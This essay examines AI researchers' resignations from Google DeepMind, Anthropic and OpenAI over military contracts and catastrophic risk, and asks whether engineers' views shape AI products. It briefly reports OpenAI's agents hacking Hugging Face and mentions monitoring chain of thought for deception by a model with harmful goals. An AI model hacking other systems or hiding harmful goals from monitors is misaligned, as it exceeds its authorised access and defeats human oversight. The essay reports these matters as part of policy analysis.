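Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for limits on government contracts. A seven-member panel would review the contracts, and Google would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report if it overruled the panel. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, asked senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received their assessment.

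He learned from a group chat at 11:45 one night that Google had signed. After that he was unable to work, and he left on June 9 without another job. He had been considering leaving since February, but thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google had refused.

Dean left Google in August, though no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title at the same time. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) gives other reasons for the turmoil at DeepMind. Dean's departure is a poor test of Turner's theory because Google had already signed the deal and Dean had not publicly set any conditions for staying.

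Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind as a research engineer in 2023. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that DeepMind had been "a dream company" where she could work close to scientists. Her project used AI to reduce carbon emissions by routing electricity more efficiently. After she learned about Nimbus, she felt hypocritical talking about such benefits, and she now calls her old work "building the nice face of the devil", according to Breese.

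Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and vacation. She told Bloomberg that when staff raised concerns, managers encouraged them to trust the leadership. In October she resigned and sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". Breese reports that she also helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. People who leave later may therefore be able to explain why they left, which Rotblat could not do.

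In July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal: René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security at Google. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that by late October the BBC had spoken to several people who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to. Even a few dozen such departures would be a tiny share of Alphabet's workforce, but they could matter within a research team.

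Neither Turner nor Liguori had taken a job in the defense industry. Their employer changed what it would sell after they joined, so their resignations are evidence that a company can stop suiting employees whose values have not changed.

### Resignations over catastrophic risk

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, Anthropic therefore lost someone working on more capable models rather than on safety research. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) quotes his statement that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself.

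Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems (The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He hoped the American labs could agree on a slower pace, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

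According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he left two months before he would have earned his first Anthropic shares. Someone who mainly wanted money would have stayed until then.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. He argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that politicians will not restrain AI companies while the public cannot see what happens inside them. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

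Some departures are harder to classify. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not explain why he was leaving. According to CNN (2026), he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Someone resigning over a weapons contract could have written the same things, so they don't establish his motive.

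### Do the two groups share motives?

People in both groups seem to have wanted their work to benefit others and to have concluded that commercial or political pressure would override their employer's principles. Turner and Coxon also gave up well-paid work without moving to a rival lab. These similarities may partly reflect whose stories become public, because someone who leaves for a better salary has no reason to publish an essay about it.

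The groups differ in what would have satisfied them. Turner wanted enforceable limits on how the military could use Gemini, and Nasr wanted Microsoft to stop supplying Israel's army. Neither demand required anyone to stop building more powerful models. Coxon resigned from the one lab that had refused the Pentagon's terms, so a ban on autonomous weapons was not enough for him. A binding agreement to slow AI development might have satisfied him, but it would not have ended the contracts Nasr objected to.

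Their political concerns also differ. Nasr and Liguori were reacting to the war in Gaza, and Turner to the conduct of American immigration officers, while Coxon's stated reasons aren't tied to a particular war or government. The remaining staff may become more comfortable with military and police customers if people like Nasr and Turner leave, or less worried about catastrophe if people like Coxon leave, and either change could happen without the other.

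However, one person can hold both sets of concerns. Biddle contrasts Liguori with researchers who fear that AI will turn against humanity, but Liguori also wrote in her letter that the race to deploy AI agents is a "terrible idea" in today's society. Turner thinks the Pentagon deal makes a catastrophe more likely. Safety researchers look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Turner expects that nobody with the right training will do this on isolated military networks, where a model with harmful goals could also use powerful infrastructure.

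People can also voice concern about catastrophe without resigning. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,200 signers by the end of July, according to Fortune (2026), compared with nearly 900 for "We Will Not Be Divided" by March. But the totals can't show which concern is more common, because Dario Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which made it easier for Anthropic's staff to sign.

### The argument for leaving

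In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern deep learning, appealed to people at the labs, some of whom he had trained. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough. He wrote that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

Bengio also said that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, meaning he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. People at the labs could be making the same mistake when they conclude they do more good by staying. People who leave can deceive themselves too, since it is comforting to think that quitting will help.

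Bengio acknowledged that staff have access to far more information and resources than outsiders, but he still wanted them to join organizations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. Bengio was recruiting as well as giving advice, which is a reason to examine his claim about where people would do most good. Offering safety researchers somewhere to go also made his proposal more practical.

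Turner makes a different case for leaving. When people pledge not to support autonomous weapons and then stay after their company removes its limits, he argues, managers and governments learn that they can ignore such pledges. Staying would weaken both that person's influence and the next promise any safety researcher makes. This argument is strongest for people like Dean who made a public commitment, and barely applies to an engineer who never promised anything.

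### The argument for staying

Benton describes the dilemma of safety researchers he knows at AI companies. If they stop, they expect less conscientious people to replace them, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Concern about who would replace them is the usual reason for staying. A worried researcher inside a lab can also influence colleagues who work on capabilities and report reckless conduct that outsiders would never see.

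When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, but stayed at the company. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time key people still at the company endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Public attention to AI risk then surged, partly because lab chief executives called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Coxon's resignation might have attracted less attention if everyone who agreed with him had already left, and Hubinger might have had no reason to speak publicly if Coxon had stayed.

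Hassabis defended staying at Google as a way to keep power. After failing to secure a semi-independent structure for DeepMind there, he decided that building trust and keeping a seat "at the table" would let him help decide safety questions when they arose. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat when Google signed the Pentagon deal, and that staff who objected still got no binding concession.

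The deal is good evidence that insiders can lose even on an issue they have publicly promised to defend, but weaker evidence that they never have influence. The Pentagon was punishing a competitor for refusing the same terms, so this decision was unusually hard to change. Turner mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, and concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Worried staff may have more success with decisions on which no government is pressuring the company, such as whether to delay a model for another month of testing.

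Some people, like many participants in the second Zurich experiment, would also rather not take part in harm even if staying would reduce it. Liguori could believe her replacement would care less and still resign without contradicting herself. But Bengio, Benton's former colleagues and Hassabis are arguing mainly about consequences, and evidence could settle much of their disagreement.

### What would settle it

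Suppose a safety researcher takes part in n decisions a year and objects in a fraction a of them. A replacement would object in a fraction b. If each objection has a probability s of changing the decision, then by leaving the researcher gives up

n × (a − b) × s

better decisions a year, assuming that the objections are right. With ten decisions, a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the loss is 0.3 a year, or about one decision every three years. If managers have learned to discount this researcher's objections, so that s is only 0.02, the loss is one decision in about 17 years. The researcher could easily do more good than that elsewhere.

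A single important decision could outweigh many others, so the formula is only a starting point. But it shows that people who warn about less conscientious replacements are assuming that a is well above b and that s is not close to zero.

Nobody seems to have published data on either. To estimate the gap between a and b, researchers would need to know who filled each vacancy and what that person believed before joining. A survey of applicants would work better than one of new staff, who may already have adopted their colleagues' views. The gap could be small if many worried people want the job, or large in a small team. Suppose 30 of a lab's 40 safety researchers think it is moving too fast, ten of those 30 resign, and only half of the ten replacements agree. The share of the team who think the lab is moving too fast would fall from 75% to about 63%.

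To estimate s, researchers would need records of which objections staff raised and whether managers then delayed a release, added a safeguard or changed a contract. Comparing a lab's decisions before and after a resignation would not be enough, because people tend to resign when a lab is already becoming less careful, so its decisions might have got worse even if they had stayed.

Departures for reasons unrelated to the lab's conduct, such as a spouse finding work abroad, would give a fairer test of whether worried staff make their teams more cautious. A study could compare many teams that lost a worried researcher this way with similar teams that lost nobody. If the affected teams became less cautious, the worried staff had been making a difference. If nothing changed, either the replacements were equally worried or the objections had never mattered, and the survey of applicants would help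 distinguish the two.

This test would measure only what a lab loses, but Bengio's advice also depends on what people achieve after they leave. Researchers would therefore have to follow people like Benton to see whether METR's evaluations change what companies do. They would also have to separate the effect of a public resignation from the effects of other events. Coxon, for example, resigned soon after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an attack he thought had already made an agreement between the labs more likely.

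## Whether builders' motives and views reach the design

People with unusual views can change a product only through decisions they make or influence, and employers rarely leave all those decisions to engineers. Engineers' views matter most where the specification leaves them a choice, as with Ruth's drone software.

### Six decisions between a person and a product

Before anyone uses an AI system, somebody has to choose the problem, the data from which the software learns, and the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to improve. Somebody also has to decide which errors to tolerate, which safeguards to add and when to release the system. Companies differ in who makes these decisions, but a typical division looks like this:

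| Decision | Who usually has the most say | What an engineer can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Customer and senior managers | Whether to work on the project |
| Data | Engineers, within a budget and privacy law | Which examples to collect, correct or leave out |
| Objective | Managers set the goal | How to turn the goal into something measurable |
| Error trade-off | Engineers, unless the customer or the law sets a limit | The default setting |
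| Safeguards | Managers and the customer, above any legal minimum | How well the safeguards work |
| Release | Senior managers | Which test results they see |

A senior manager has often decided to build the system for a particular client before engineers start work, according to a contributor to Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022). Staff responsible for ethics often lack the power to turn the client away.

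According to *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), developers have the most influence when they turn a task into working software. The paper's example is a team that has to keep birds off a property. A net, a loudspeaker and poison would all do that, and the customer may not have said which to use.

Interviews with 40 developers, summarized in *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), suggest that they have some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often don't realize how many ethical decisions they make. Their views may therefore have the most effect on choices that look purely technical.

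### The match threshold in face recognition

Face-recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the software picks the wrong person, but increases misses, in which it fails to find the right one.

Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches a year against a database of one million faces, and the person it wants is in the database in 500 of those searches. Scores for two different people follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for two photographs of the same person average 6, with the same spread. These figures are invented and do not describe a real product. With a threshold of t, the force can expect

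false matches = 1,000 × 1,000,000 × (1 − Φ(t))

misses = 500 × Φ(t − 6)

| Threshold | False matches a year | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31,671 | 11 |
| 4.5 | 3,398 | 33 |
| 5 | 287 | 79 |
| 5.5 | 19 | 154 |

At a threshold of 4, the software correctly rejects 99.997% of pairs that show different people. Because each search makes a million comparisons, the police still get about 32 wrong names every time.

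Whoever chooses a threshold has to judge how bad a miss is compared with a false match. Moving from 4.5 to 5 avoids about 3,100 false matches and adds 46 misses, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a miss is less than about 68 times as bad as a false match. Moving from 5 to 5.5 avoids only 268 more false matches and adds 75 misses, which is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a miss is less than about 3.6 times as bad. An engineer who considers a miss 10 times as bad would choose 5, and one who considers it 100 times as bad would choose 4.5, which produces nearly 12 times as many false matches as 5.

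An engineer's opinions about crime could affect the product in this way without anyone discussing politics. But the police could change the setting, or a law could cap the rate of false matches. The engineer's choice would then matter only as a default, which could still have a large effect if few customers changed it. Ruth's team faces the same kind of choice when it sets the confidence level for marking a target.

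### Giving 400 engineers the same task

The threshold example shows how engineers' views could matter, but not whether different engineers build different software. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) compared programs that about 400 engineers wrote for the same task, which was to predict people's math performance from biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then applied their program to 20,000 new people. About 80% of the engineers were in a university's machine learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

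The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- The first received training data that did not fairly represent the population, a common flaw in real data.
- The second received data without this flaw.
- The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the flaw.

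Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance. They tested the programs for bias by having them evaluate candidates who were identical except for their sex.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. Engineers who received better data spent more hours on their programs and responded more to rewards, which accounted for about a third of the benefit of better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing random variation rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

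Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased programs. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, and this was clearest for gender. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to go in the same direction than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

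Averaging the outputs of two equally accurate programs reduces the mean squared error to (1 + r)/2 of its original level, where r is the correlation between their errors. This removes a tenth of the error if r is 0.8 and three-tenths if r is 0.4. A company with a uniform staff could therefore lose accuracy even if each engineer were as good as anyone else. A more varied staff would help only if the company combined their independent work, which a mixed team writing one program under one lead engineer may not do.

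The experiment comes closest to a direct test of Schneider's idea, which would have teams with different views build from the same specification. However, it compared engineers mainly by demographic group and did not measure their motives. The engineers' task, predicting math scores, also leaves less room for political or moral judgment than choosing a police force's match threshold. The experiment's strongest lesson for high-stakes AI is that an employer can change software considerably by changing the data, without replacing any engineers.

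### What AI practitioners value

Another worry is that AI practitioners have the wrong priorities for the people their systems affect. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared 175 practitioners with 743 people chosen to match the US population. Removing inattentive respondents left 140 practitioners and 516 members of the public.

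Each person picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. The public picked safety most often, at 76%, and more than 60% also picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When the researchers described particular systems, such as one that predicts disease or one that recommends films, practitioners also rated most of the values as less important than the public did.

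Taken alone, this suggests that practitioners might build less safe systems than the public wants. But designers usually have to trade one value against another, and the groups were more alike when Jakesch and colleagues asked about such conflicts. Majorities in every group put privacy ahead of performance, and safety ahead of users' autonomy. Practitioners favored fairness over performance more often than the public did, but they did not differ significantly from the public on any of the five conflicts once the researchers adjusted for politics, sex and other characteristics. The survey included only 140 practitioners, so it could have missed modest differences.

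Among the practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explained about 27% of the original gap in how the two groups valued fairness. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, which may have attracted people who already cared about AI ethics. Engineers at an arms company could have quite different priorities. The survey covered what practitioners said they valued, not what they had built.

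### Whose ideology a language model reflects

Both of these studies predate ChatGPT. Researchers have since looked for the makers' views in the behavior of language models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. Each model rated, in a new conversation, how favorable its description was. This method avoids asking models directly about their politics, since the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

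Western models were relatively favorable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from China were particularly critical of people associated with opposition to the Chinese state. Models from the same country also differed, with Google's Gemini more favorable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok.

These patterns don't show that a model copies its staff's opinions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, contrary to what most people would predict from the companies' reputations. In China, Baidu's model was more favorable to China and Russia than Alibaba's. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad, so the difference may reflect the intended customers. They did not try to identify causes, because most companies reveal too little about how they make their models.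 Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the study later appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The companies have replaced the models it tested.

Separating the possible causes requires comparisons that hold some of them constant:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two languages | Company, staff and policy | The language and the text written in it |
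| One model before and after post-training | The initial training data | Staff views, company policy, law or the post-training data |
| Two companies in one country, same language | Country and language | Staff views, company policy, training data or intended customers |
| Two teams with the same policy and data | Everything except the people | The people's views or skills |

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made the first two comparisons. They used seven pairs of small models. Each pair was a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and the chat model that the same company made from it through post-training. Post-training teaches a model how to behave, typically with selected examples and ratings of its answers. They gave the models short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one over one country shooting down the other's aircraft, and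 had them choose which country had acted more justifiably.

Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China. After post-training, three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models had moved in its favor. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from nearly even odds to favoring China by about 18 to 1.

If each model were equally likely to move towards or away from its makers' country, at least six of the seven would move the same way one time in eight. Bladon and Bent found stronger evidence when they took the size of the changes into account (p = 0.032). However, the readings for two of the pairs are doubtful, because one base model behaved as if it had already had some post-training and another almost never gave either of the permitted answers. Without those pairs, four of five models moved towards their makers' side, and a split at least that uneven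 would occur by chance three times in eight. The change in Qwen is convincing on its own, but the evidence for a general pattern is not yet convincing.

The language of the question also mattered. Mistral's French-made chat model disfavored France when asked in English but favored it when asked in French. It was the same model both times, so its makers' opinions alone cannot explain the difference.

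The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* claims more than the comparison can show. Post-training uses data too, and the people who do it may be following a manager's instructions or the law. An Alibaba engineer with no strong feelings about China could have made the same change to Qwen as a patriotic one. Only the last comparison in the table would isolate the engineers' own contribution, and Cowgill and colleagues' experiment comes closest to it.

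### What engineers could not change

The strongest case against individual influence comes from engineers who build things they object to. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of 421 software developers in which over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. Some may have regretted a project only after finishing it, but many products evidently don't match their makers' values.

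Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people about their past ethical concerns over software and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). According to Abdalla and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, these concerns were usually about how others would use the technology, which the engineers had little power over, and less often about its design.

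Even a concern about design could fail to change the product. One engineer, assigned to build an app that tracked employees' locations, suggested switching off the tracking whenever employees left the work site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's movements but refused to pay for the extra work. Another engineer, who worked on software that rounded properties' coordinates and could wrongly deny owners insurance, proposed a third answer, "check further", for properties near a boundary. The engineer's manager threatened dismissal. Like the match threshold, this was a trade-off between errors, but here the client made the decision.

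Some builders did change the product. A researcher who worried about surveillance persuaded managers to stop trying to identify the person in a photograph and instead work on checking whether two photographs show the same person. The managers agreed because the researcher argued that the team was understaffed. An outsider reading the company's records would see a decision about resources and miss the moral motive.

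Resignations had mixed effects. One person said the company hired a replacement. Another, the only competent developer on a project, thought leaving had probably ended it. An engineer's influence therefore depends partly on how hard they are to replace, as Turner assumed when he focused his campaign at Google on Jeff Dean. Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns, so their cases show how influence succeeds or fails but not how often.

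### How divided work hides responsibility

Engineers who could change a product may also think its effects are someone else's responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Nearly all AI systems combine components that other people made. A vision system that guards a power plant might start as academic research, become a free pretrained model and then reach a contractor who adapts it to the plant's cameras.

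Interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they usually thought someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with it. One compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun." Another, who had built a demonstration of machine translation, thought the client who deployed such a system was responsible for any bias in it.

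People closer to the final use saw the risks more clearly, but companies could still shield them from details of that use. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defense clients was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, which let engineers "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. If a client used the software to train drone pilots, the engineers who built it might never need to know much about that.

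Dividing the work helps engineers manage complicated software, but it can also affect who takes responsibility for risks, even if nobody intends that. It also makes a product's faults harder to trace to the kind of people who built it. If a dozen teams each leave a risk to the next team, the system can be dangerous even though every engineer would have objected to the finished product. An employer who hired more scrupulous engineers in their place but divided the work the same way might get much the same result.

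More recent interviews suggest that this attitude persists. A machine learning engineer quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026) said AI developers could think, "I am just using someone else's component."

### What the customer asks for

A customer can settle a design question before any engineer considers it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, September 2026) described a contract document that the publication obtained through a lawsuit. The document required OpenAI to test and refine models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

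A refusal rate involves the same kind of trade-off as a match threshold, because a model that refuses often will turn down some legitimate requests and one that rarely refuses will carry out some harmful ones. A contract that demands minimal refusals sets the balance between these errors, whatever the engineers think about war. The engineers could still influence how the model behaves when it does refuse, or argue about which requests should count.

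OpenAI disputes that it ever agreed to this wording. It says the document was an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said it was not the final version. Nobody has released the full contract, and the government blacked out the corresponding passage in the version of February 27. The document is therefore better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what OpenAI delivered, for which it is poor evidence.

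If OpenAI's account is right, a supplier can sometimes remove a contract term it dislikes, but this does not show whether engineers, lawyers or executives objected. Anthropic's refusal to drop its own limits was also a company decision. In both cases, staff views could have affected the product by influencing what executives were willing to sign.

Other documents show that the labs also influence the military. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models. The Pentagon could brief them on its missions and on threats, and it hoped this exchange would help refine the models over time. Lab employees who advise the Pentagon may therefore help define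 the problem their colleagues later have to solve.

OpenAI's February amendment also lets the company send engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combat commands. If these engineers are volunteers, they will probably be more comfortable with military work than their colleagues. They will also be the ones who tell OpenAI what its military users need, so even a few of them could have a large effect on the product.

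### Three proposed blind spots

Critics often suggest that AI builders are too far removed from the people they might harm, trust technical fixes too much, and believe that nobody can stop the technology. Each of these traits could make a product worse, but only if it is common among builders and affects a decision they control. Blaming selection also requires evidence that people with the trait are more likely to become builders or remain builders.

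| Proposed blind spot | Common among builders | Caused by who joins or stays | Changes the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from those harmed | Moderate evidence | Weak evidence; the division of work is a better explanation | Plausible, but weak evidence |
| Confidence in technical fixes | Weak evidence | Very weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Belief that the technology is inevitable | Moderate evidence at frontier labs | Weak evidence | Indirect evidence only |

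The evidence for distance is the best of the three. Widder and Nafus found the same attitude in people from several kinds of organization and at different points in the supply chain. But 27 interviews cannot establish how common it is, and the interviewees could see possible harms when they stepped outside their role as engineers. This suggests that the attitude comes more from how companies organize the work than from the kind of person who chooses it. Sending engineers to military commands would bring them closer to the soldiers who use their software, but not necessarily to the people those soldiers target.

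Some engineers think mainly in terms of technical fixes. One told Widder and colleagues that quality is "the core of ethics" for a software developer. Others in the study recognized that changing the code would not help when they objected to the product's purpose, such as selling people loans they could not afford. Cowgill and colleagues showed that a technical remedy can fail because engineers don't apply it, but they did not measure the engineers' confidence in it. Neither team compared engineers with other professionals, who may be just as inclined to favor the solutions they know how to build.

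Jasmine Sun's interviews showed that belief in inevitability is easy to find at frontier labs. The UCL survey linked the belief that AGI is inevitable to support for fast development, though either view could have led to the other. Selection on beliefs could make this belief more common inside the labs than outside, but no representative survey of lab staff exists to test this.

Also, the belief is a blind spot only if it is wrong or if people apply it to decisions it doesn't justify. A manager may be right that a rival will release a similar model within three months. That could be a reason to keep developing the company's own model, but it is a much weaker reason to skip a month of testing before release, because the rival's model would not make the company's any safer.
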